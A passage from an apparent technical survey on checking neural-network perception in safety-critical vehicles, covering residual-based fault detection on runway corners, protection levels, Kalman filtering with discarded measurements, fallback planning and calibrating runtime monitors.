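$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma.$$

The loss penalizes large errors more heavily when $\sigma$ is small, but it also includes a term that grows with $\sigma$ on every image. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error for images of that kind.

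Valentin and colleagues trained three versions on runway images from the public LARD dataset and compared them to the same networks with a standard output layer. The table gives the mean error on 1,261 validation images.

| Network | Standard output layer (pixels) | Weighted average (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. The pixels are from a 224 × 224 crop. Valentin and colleagues shrank the image first if the runway was too large to fit, so one of these pixels can cover several in the original. They also chose each crop to contain the whole runway, so the test doesn't include the first stage's errors.

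The predicted standard deviations matched the observed errors fairly well but were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

### Checking the corners against each other

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position and clock error from the signals of several satellites. If it receives more signals than it needs, it can check whether they agree. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), and Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners.

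Four corners have eight coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for checking. Close to the true pose, the geometry is approximately linear:

$$z=H\beta+v+f.$$

Here $z$ holds the eight coordinates, measured from a nearby reference pose and divided by their predicted standard deviations. $H$ now describes how each coordinate changes with the pose, $v$ is ordinary error, and $f$ is a fault, such as a corner marked in the wrong place. The residual is what remains after subtracting the best-fitting pose:

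$$r=z-H\hat\beta=(I-HH^\dagger)(v+f),\qquad H^\dagger=(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top.$$

If there is no fault and the ordinary errors are independent, Gaussian and of the predicted size, the squared length of the residual follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that it exceeds a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. The threshold is therefore $2\ln1000\approx13.8$ for a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and about 23 for a rate of one in 100,000.

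These rates depend on the network's predicted standard deviations. If the real ones are 20% larger, the squared residual is 44% larger on average, and a threshold of 13.8 gives about eight false alarms per thousand images instead of one.

The residual compares points within a single image, so a fault that shows up in it keeps showing up for as long as the fault lasts. In the car-following example, by contrast, the innovations shrank as the filter absorbed the bias.

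Valentin and colleagues computed the squared residual for their validation images and found that it closely followed the theoretical distribution. They then simulated a mistake the network had made, in which it placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. When they shifted the far end by that amount in every validation image, the residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the test can catch this kind of gross error on these images, but it provides little evidence about how often such errors occur or whether the test can catch other kinds.

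### Faults that leave no residual

Suppose the network reports all four corners 13 pixels too far to the right. With a long lens, turning the aircraft by a tenth of a degree would put the corners in almost the same places. The program finds that turned pose, and the residual is close to zero.

A fault $f$ generally has two parts. The first, $HH^\dagger f$, looks exactly like a change of pose, so it causes an error in the pose estimate that the test cannot detect. Only the second part appears in the residual, and it does not affect the pose estimate.

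Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets worse as the errors at different corners become more correlated. If the errors are all perfectly correlated, the fault becomes undetectable. This matters because one network marks all the corners in the same image, so anything that causes an error at one corner may well cause errors at others.

### The protection level

Some faults will pass the test, so a landing system needs a bound on the error they could cause. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates this bound, called a protection level, from the geometry of each image. Each protection level applies to one component of the pose, such as height, and holds with a stated probability even if there is an undetected fault. The estimate may be used if the protection level is below the alert limit, which is the largest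 error tolerable for the operation. Otherwise the system counts as unavailable.

The calculation starts with a list of fault hypotheses, each of which is a set of corners that might be wrong. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They allow a total probability of 1 in 100,000 that the error exceeds the protection level without an alarm, and split this probability equally between ordinary errors and faults.

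With four corners, the probability that exactly one is faulty is about 4 in 10,000. The faults' half of the budget is 5 in a million, so the test may miss a harmful fault at most about 1.25% of the time. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this means that the fault must contribute a length of about 7 to the residual before the test catches it reliably enough. Call this length $\bar\lambda$. The protection level for component $j$ is

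$$\mathrm{PL}_j=\bar\lambda\,\max_S g_{S,j}+k\,\sigma_j.$$

The second term covers ordinary errors. $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the estimate, and $k$ is about 4.6, because a Gaussian error exceeds 4.6 standard deviations about once in 200,000 cases. In the first term, the slope $g_{S,j}$ is the error that a fault causes in the estimate, divided by the length that the fault adds to the residual. The program calculates this slope for the worst possible fault under each hypothesis $S$ and takes the largest.

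Beyer Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with a noise of one pixel in each coordinate. A rough hand calculation for an aircraft 1 km from the runway shows where the slope comes from. If the network marks a near corner too far to the side, each pixel of error changes the estimated distance by about 2.7 m but adds only 0.044 to the residual, so the slope is about 61 m. It is steep because the estimated distance depends almost entirely on how wide the near end looks. The far end could reveal the error, but its apparent width changes only a sixteenth as much with distance.

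A residual length of 7 thus corresponds to an error of about 430 m, and ordinary noise adds another 18 m. This agrees with the error of over 400 m that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues report. A weakness of the formula is that it assumes linear geometry. Without that approximation, the same calculation gives an undetected error of up to roughly 480 m, which exceeds the bound.

### Distance, number of points and noise

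| Points on the runway | Distance to the runway | Orientation | Bound on the distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 km | Estimated from the image | Over 700 m |
| 4 | 2 km | Known from another sensor | Under 140 m |
| 4 | 1 km | Estimated from the image | Over 400 m |
| 20 | 1 km | Estimated from the image | About 32 m |
| 30 | 1 km | Estimated from the image | Under 26 m |

The bounds for the sideways and vertical errors are much smaller. At 2 km, with four corners and the orientation taken from the image, they lie between 24 and 52 m, which is still large for a runway whose edges are 25 m from its centreline.

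If another sensor supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain, with five degrees of freedom for checking, and the bound falls to about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. But the calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact. The simulated camera has about 128 pixels per degree, so an orientation error of a tenth of a degree would move every corner by about 13 pixels, while the assumed noise is one pixel. A real system would have to account for that error.

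The error from ordinary noise shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of points $n$ grows. More points also make it harder for one faulty point to shift the estimate unnoticed. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues show that the error term for undetected faults shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $n^{-3/4}$.

Both terms are proportional to the pixel noise, so if a network's errors are 20% larger than it predicts, the protection level should be 20% larger too.

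### Which points can fail together

Without limits on the faults, every protection level would be infinite. A fault that moves all the points to where they would appear from another pose leaves no residual, so the test would miss it at any size. The protection level is finite only because the list of hypotheses excludes such faults, or because they are considered too rare to matter.

With only four corners, the list of faults the method can cover is very short. It can detect a fault only if the remaining corners are enough to determine the pose. Three corners have six coordinates, just enough for the six unknowns, so the method can cover one faulty corner but not two. Two faulty corners can be wrong in four coordinates, but the residual has only two degrees of freedom, so some of these faults cannot be detected. In the simulated geometry, if the network marks both near corners 50 pixels too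 far to the right, the estimated position moves about 9 m sideways while the residual stays practically zero. Doubling the fault doubles the error and still triggers no alarm.

A network's mistakes probably do not stay within this limit. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues give a misidentified runway edge as an example of a fault, and an edge has a corner at each end. Misplacing the far end by 184 m also moves two corners. The residual test caught that error in the 2025 experiment, but the 2026 bound does not cover it, and the test might miss it elsewhere. In the simulated view from 1 km, the far corners would move about 13 pixels vertically and 2 pixels sideways. The estimate would fit the vertical shift with an error of about 2.4 m in height and a small change in pitch, leaving only the sideways shift for the test to detect. At the threshold of 13.8, that shift would trigger an alarm only about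 a third of the time.

Assuming that corners fail independently can greatly understate the probability of two simultaneous faults. With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per corner, independence implies that two or more of the four fail together about 6 times in 100 million. If one failure in ten also affected a second corner, the probability of a double fault would be about 4 in 100,000, which is four times the whole risk budget.

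With at least five marked points, the method can also cover two faults at once. Covering the second fault made the bound only moderately larger in the simulations, and the difference shrank as the number of points grew. However, if the network confuses an edge containing 15 of 30 points with the edge of the paved shoulder, a list of single and double faults does not include the error. Nagao and Machida found that even different detectors often fail on the same objects, and here all the points come from one network. Points of different kinds, such as painted markings, might fail more independently, but someone would have to measure that.

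The failure probability is also an assumption. Satellite operators have long records of faults, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues note that nothing similar exists for networks that mark runway points. They leave measuring the probability and testing on real images to future work. Confirming a rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent images without a fault, and the result would apply only to similar conditions.

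### Runway corners as measurements for a Kalman filter

Protection levels for single images do not use the aircraft's motion. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system that passes each position estimate to an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems by linearizing around the current estimate. The filter combines the camera with satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a radio altimeter, and it requires a covariance for every camera measurement.

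The method leaves a trained network unchanged and adds a small component that predicts a covariance matrix for each corner. The method then rescales these matrices using separate calibration images. Leaving the network unchanged helps in aviation because changing its outputs could mean repeating the certification work.

Klushyn and colleagues used an Airbus collection of more than a million real images, taken by day and night from about 6 km away to touchdown. The predicted uncertainty in the image matched the observed errors well. A Gaussian distribution fitted runway corners much better than it fitted the joints of people in everyday photographs, where a heavier-tailed distribution was needed. Klushyn and colleagues think this is because runways vary less in shape and are seldom partly hidden.

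The estimated uncertainty of the resulting aircraft position was less accurate. The paper attributes this to the linear approximation, which is poor when the runway is far away and small in the image, and to treating the camera's calibration as exact. Better predictions of the runway corners would fix neither problem. The paper also checks coverage only up to 99%, whereas a protection level relies on the distribution being accurate for errors expected once in 200,000 cases.

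Because the filter assumes uncorrelated errors, Klushyn and colleagues compute each position from a single image rather than smoothing over several. This removes one source of correlation but leaves another, the similarity of successive images. The paper reports no results for the filter, so it is unclear how much the remaining correlation matters.

The most worrying result comes from a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas airport, a distribution shift from the training data. The network failed in several images, and the predicted covariances did not consistently reflect these failures. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a filter would then give unreliable measurements too much weight. They recommend additional safeguards, including integrity checks like RAIM.

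### Two other ways to bound the error

*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) does not assume anything about how a network fails. Its method divides the possible views of the runway into small cells and calculates in advance which pixels the runway could occupy in each. Given a new black-and-white image, the program takes each cell, keeps only that cell's pixels, and checks whether they form the outline of a runway. The matching cell limits where the aircraft can be. If a trained network's estimate lies outside these limits, the program replaces it with the centre of the cell.

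They prove that the error is then at most $4L\delta$, where $\delta$ is the radius of a cell and $L$ limits how much the aircraft's state can change for a given change in the image. The bound involves no probabilities and holds however badly the network behaves. However, the proof assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no other object affects the pixels close to the real one. The first assumption is a serious restriction, since Bougacha and colleagues note that 80% of commercial air traffic uses airports with at least two runways.

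The test used a model runway 30 cm long and 27 cells, with the sideways position fixed. Preparing the cells took about nine hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report errors for two images, both within the bound. The test demonstrates the idea, but a full-size approach with all six pose variables would need far more cells.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first stage of the landing system. The crop has to contain the whole runway, or the second network may not see all the corners. Ordinary detectors produce boxes that overlap the runway very well but almost never contain all of it. Zouzou and colleagues therefore used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes, with a separate margin for each side. They accepted a failure probability of 30%, divided equally among the four sides. The enlarged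 boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77% of cases, with average margins of only 7 to 12 pixels per side.

These results confirm the theory for data from the same source, but a landing system could not accept a failure in one in four images. Under the sample-size rule for conformal prediction, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would require about 400,000 calibration images, because each side of the box gets only a quarter of that probability. The guarantee also covers only the box, not the aircraft's position.

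### Test data and regulation

Public data are still far from what such guarantees would need. The new version of LARD contains about 110,000 synthetic images from 260 large airports, with separate airports for training and testing, but it covers only good weather. Two of its five image sources are flight simulators that could add fog or rain later. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for precision approaches, produces continuous camera and inertial data with the true position at every moment. Researchers can use these data to develop integrity monitoring for whole approaches, but PASS does not calculate protection levels.

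Aviation already requires integrity monitoring for navigation. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues explain that standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Federal Aviation Administration limit the risk of an undetected position error, and that an operation is unavailable if the protection level exceeds the alert limit. These rules were developed around satellite signals, whose faults are well documented. A camera system would have to justify its fault probabilities in another way.

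Rules for the networks themselves are less developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act and opened them for three months of consultation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover systems that assist people (level 1) and systems that work with people (level 2). A system that lands an aircraft without human involvement would go beyond both levels. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

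Manufacturers have begun proposing neural networks before general rules are in place. UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation document on the regulator's website, records that EASA had already received a proposal to include a neural network in a product under certification. The document sets out a special condition, an additional requirement for a design that the existing codes do not cover. In practice, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the evidence for a network is often mainly its accuracy on images kept out of training. Such a test can measure how large the errors usually are, but a protection level also depends on how often several points fail together, and a dataset of ordinary approaches may contain few or no examples of this.

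## After the alarm: discarding, correcting or falling back

When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, a pilot can break off the landing and climb away. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the detector's current output is trustworthy, makes a vehicle safer only if the vehicle also has a safe response to an alarm. The vehicle can discard the suspect measurement, replace it with a more cautious one, or switch to a plan that does not need the detector.

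### Discarding the measurement

A filter can skip its update and rely on its prediction, as it does when a detection is missing. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied this for sensor readings that get lost in a wireless network. They treat a lost reading as a measurement with infinite variance, which reduces the gain to zero. Consider a single quantity that grows by a factor $a$ per step if nothing corrects it. The variance of the filter's prediction then follows

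$$P_{k+1}=a^2P_k+Q-\gamma_k\,\frac{a^2P_k^2}{P_k+R},$$

where $\gamma_k$ is 1 if the reading arrives and 0 if it is lost.

The reported variance grows with every discarded reading, whereas a biased measurement leaves it unchanged. In the car-following example, discarding ten frames in a row raises the reported standard deviation from 0.71 to 2.3 m. A controller that keeps a margin of three standard deviations would therefore increase that margin from 2.1 to 7 m.

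How many readings the filter can lose depends on $a$. Each loss multiplies the variance by at least $a^2$, and a single arrival brings it back down to at most $a^2R+Q$. If a share $\lambda$ of the readings arrives and losses are independent, the probability of $n$ losses in a row is $(1-\lambda)^n$, while the variance grows by a factor of about $a^{2n}$. The average variance therefore stays finite only if $(1-\lambda)a^2<1$, or

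$$\lambda>1-\frac1{a^2}.$$

For $a=1.1$, this critical rate is about 17%, and an uncorrected error would double in about 0.7 seconds at ten images a second. For $a=1.25$, the critical rate is 36%, and in Sinopoli and colleagues' simulation the error grew dramatically when 30% of the readings arrived but not when 40% did. In the car-following example $a=1$, so any positive share of readings is enough.

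An estimate can have a finite average variance and still be useless. With $a=1.1$ and 20% of the readings arriving, the average variance is at least 31 times the process variance $Q$. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the critical rate also depends on how engineers measure the error. For the average absolute error, the same reasoning with $a$ in place of $a^2$ gives a critical rate of 9%, compared with 17% for the variance. Between these two rates, rare but very long sequences of lost readings make the average squared error infinite while the average absolute error stays finite. Neither average gives the probability that the error will exceed a safety margin during a run.

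For systems with several state variables, Sinopoli and colleagues could generally give only upper and lower bounds on the critical rate. Mo and Sinopoli later calculated the exact value for a wider class of systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010).

### When rejections come in runs

A monitor that rejects one foggy image will probably reject the next one too. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, model such runs with two probabilities. The failure rate $p$ is the probability that a loss follows an arrival, and the recovery rate $q$ is the probability that an arrival follows a loss. A finite average variance requires

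$$a^2(1-q)<1.$$

This condition does not contain $p$, so it doesn't matter how rare losses are. Suppose $a=1.1$ and the monitor rejects only 1% of images, but after each rejection it rejects the next image 90% of the time. Then $q=0.1$ and $a^2(1-q)\approx1.09$, so the average variance grows without limit. If rejections were independent, the same filter could lose 80% of its measurements and the average variance would stay bounded.

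For a single quantity, the condition on $q$ is also sufficient. With several state variables, the filter may need several readings close together to determine the state, so the failure rate also matters. In an example with three variables and a recovery rate of 50%, Wu and colleagues prove that the average variance stays finite for failure rates up to 46.5%. The variance diverged when the failure rate was 99%.

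Both theories assume that every reading that arrives has only ordinary errors. Unlike a wireless network, which loses readings regardless of their content, a monitor discards only the readings it flags as faulty, so the faults it misses still enter the filter. Discarding measurements therefore protects the vehicle only from faults that the monitor detects, and only if those faults end soon enough.

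### Correcting the measurement

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) keep using the detector's output but interpret it cautiously. Their method starts from a perception contract, which assigns to each true state a set of outputs that the detector may produce in that state. The set must include every output the real detector produces there, which they call conformance, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe for every output in the set.

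A moving vehicle has the detector's output but not the true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to compute the set of states that could have produced each output. From this set, they select the riskiest state in which the controller can still keep the vehicle safe, and give the controller the measurement that a perfect detector would have reported there. For example, if the detector reports a car 30 m ahead and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 33 m, the controller acts as if it were 22 m. The correction runs on every output, so it needs no separate alarm.

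They prove that the vehicle stays safe under three assumptions: the controller is safe with a perfect detector, conformance holds, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The third assumption is natural for the distance to the car ahead, since braking that is hard enough at 22 m is also hard enough at 30 m. It is harder to satisfy for steering. The paper illustrates risk by the distance from the lane's centre, so cars at the left and right edges have equal risk but must steer in opposite directions. If the set contains both edges, choosing the riskiest state can steer the car the wrong way.

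Conformance is the weakest assumption in practice. Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on 5,000 pairs of true states and detector outputs to learn the reversed contract. Because the network's parameters are random, querying it repeatedly with the same output gives a set of possible states. On test data, this set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

They tested the correction in CARLA on a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods made 54 scenarios. With perfect measurements, the car was safe in all of them. With two learned detectors, one for cars and one for lanes, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made another 33 safe and left 12 unsafe. Trips in those 33 were on average 2.8% longer than with perfect measurements.

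The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering method, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. Miao and colleagues found that conformance had failed in all 12 unrecovered scenarios. But with conformance at 91.2%, it probably also failed at times in many of the recovered scenarios, so the theorem does not fully explain why they stayed safe in the experiments.

### Always keeping a way out

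Discarding and correcting both leave the vehicle dependent on a detector that may have stopped working. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) ensure that the vehicle can operate without the detector if necessary. They assume that some simpler measurements, such as a drone's orientation and velocity from its internal sensors, stay accurate throughout. These measurements do not determine the full state, so the drone still needs its camera for its normal task.

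A recovery set is a set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain indefinitely using only the fallback measurements. Let $g(x)$ be the fallback measurement in state $x$, and $\pi_R$ the rule that converts it into an action. A set $X_R$ of safe states is a recovery set if

$$f\big(x,\pi_R(g(x)),w\big)\in X_R$$

for every state $x$ in $X_R$ and every possible disturbance $w$, where $f$ gives the next state. A drone that has landed in a field is in a recovery set, because it stays safe with its motors off.

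The vehicle must also be able to reach that set after the detector fails. The method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. At each step it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, without leaving the safe set, for every disturbance and every detector error within a chosen bound.

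The two plans must begin with the same action, so after carrying it out, the vehicle has completed the first step of a valid fallback plan. If the monitor sounds the alarm at the next step, the vehicle continues with that plan, which the controller computed from the last trusted estimate. Otherwise, the controller computes a new pair of plans.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe if a valid pair of plans exists at the start and the monitor raises the alarm no later than when the error first exceeds its bound. After the alarm, the detector's error can be arbitrarily large because the vehicle no longer uses its outputs. The measurement-robust safety filter, by contrast, needs an error bound for as long as it operates.

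In one simulation, a drone had to fly over a road where it must not land. It slowed on the near side, where it could still land safely, and crossed only once it had found a fallback plan that ended on the far side. With a comparison planner that looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed, the drone came down on the road. The monitor was perfect in these drone simulations, so they test only the planning.

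### Calibrating the alarm

Sinha and colleagues calibrate a real monitor with recordings in which the detector fails. From each recording, they take the uncertainty score at the moment the error first exceeds its bound. If they have 99 such scores and want the monitor to miss 5% of faults, they set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest score. By the ranking argument of conformal prediction, a new fault from the same source then has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold.

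Their general bound on the miss rate is slightly looser. For a target $\delta$ and $n$ recorded faults, it is

$$\delta+\frac1{n+1}+D,$$

where $D$ measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones. If the weather has the same distribution as before and engineers record the faults with the same fallback controller, using a perfect monitor, $D$ is zero. This solves the problem of a new controller changing the states visited, because the controller behaves in the same way in both cases until the first fault.

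The test used a realistic simulation of an aircraft taxiing on a runway. The detector had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the weather could worsen during a run. The fallback was to brake to a stop. In an initial demonstration without it, rain made the aircraft run off the runway in all 20 runs shown. For the uncertainty score, Sinha and colleagues trained a second network to compress and reconstruct clear-weather images, then measured how badly it reconstructed each new image.

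The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms even when the permitted miss rate was as low as 5%. With a permitted failure probability of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it stopped, it would have failed if it had continued.

The other stops were unnecessary, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the imperfect score. The method also cannot return to normal operation after a fault, so a single bad image can end the trip. A suitable recovery set can also be hard to find. Stopping is safe on an empty runway but can be dangerous on a fast road, where cars in the 2024 BlueCruise crashes hit stationary vehicles.

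### The monitor's own errors

If the detector fails in one run in a thousand and the monitor catches 95% of these faults in time, one run in 20,000 is left unprotected. The monitor has to catch 95% of the faults that occur in real use, which are hard to collect. Calibrating it to a 5% miss rate takes at least 20 recorded faults, or about 20,000 ordinary runs at this fault rate. Engineers can produce faults faster by simulating rain or fog, but real faults may differ. If half of the real faults have another cause, such as a dirty lens, and the monitor misses 50% of those, one run in about 3,600 is unprotected.

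False alarms can also cause accidents, sometimes more than missed faults do. Suppose the same monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of fault-free runs. In 100,000 runs with 100 faults, it would catch 95 faults and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. If each fallback had a 1% chance of causing an accident, the false alarms would cause about ten accidents, while missed faults would cause at most five. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that false alarms can teach operators to disregard the alerts. Uber's designers had delayed emergency braking because of false alarms.

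A monitor's errors depend partly on what it is designed to detect. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish between monitors that check operating conditions (such as the weather), monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data, and monitors designed to predict whether the detector will fail. They note that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to failure, because a detector can handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones.

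Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor on images in which a detector, YOLOv8, had missed a person. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal signals with those of DINO, a general vision model, and rejects an image if they differ too much. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone.

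Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. In the images that the new monitor accepted, it found 84.5%. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. YOLOv8 still missed about 15% of the people in the images the new monitor accepted, though some may have been too small or too well hidden to matter to a vehicle.

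The advantage shrank after a distribution shift. Among images with rain, snow or fog, YOLOv8 found 71.4% of the people in those the new monitor accepted and 67.3 to 68.3% in those the three standard methods accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold they had set on ordinary images, as a vehicle would have to in unexpected weather.

### When a monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs

Engineers usually build a detector of unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, since they can't collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when this can work. They call the problem learnable if, with enough familiar examples, some method gets close to the lowest achievable error rate whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

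Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably not learnable in general if the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar. Even when the two kinds don't overlap, it still isn't learnable in general if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detection rules have limited complexity, as those of ordinary neural networks do. So we shouldn't expect one method to work everywhere. The task is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

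Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that allowing arbitrarily complex rules doesn't help, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%.

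Stronger guarantees are possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A monitor that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts almost all familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that engineers can calculate the required number of examples in advance if the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known size. Similar results hold without this separation if the probability density of either kind of input is smooth enough, with known limits on how fast it can change.

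These conditions are difficult to check for a camera. Fog thickens gradually, so there may be no gap between clear and foggy images, and engineers cannot measure $\tau$ without knowing the unfamiliar inputs. Covering all familiar inputs would also take an enormous number of examples when each picture has thousands of pixels. Dean and Recht found that it takes an enormous number even for a few dimensions.

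The impossibility results do not apply to monitors that use other information. Sinha and colleagues use recorded faults, so their guarantee covers new faults of the same kind. The residual test for runway corners uses the runway's known dimensions, so it can catch some faults that nobody has recorded. If an attacker controls every relevant sensor, Khazraei and colleagues' result means the alarm may never sound, and the vehicle would then never start its fallback plan.
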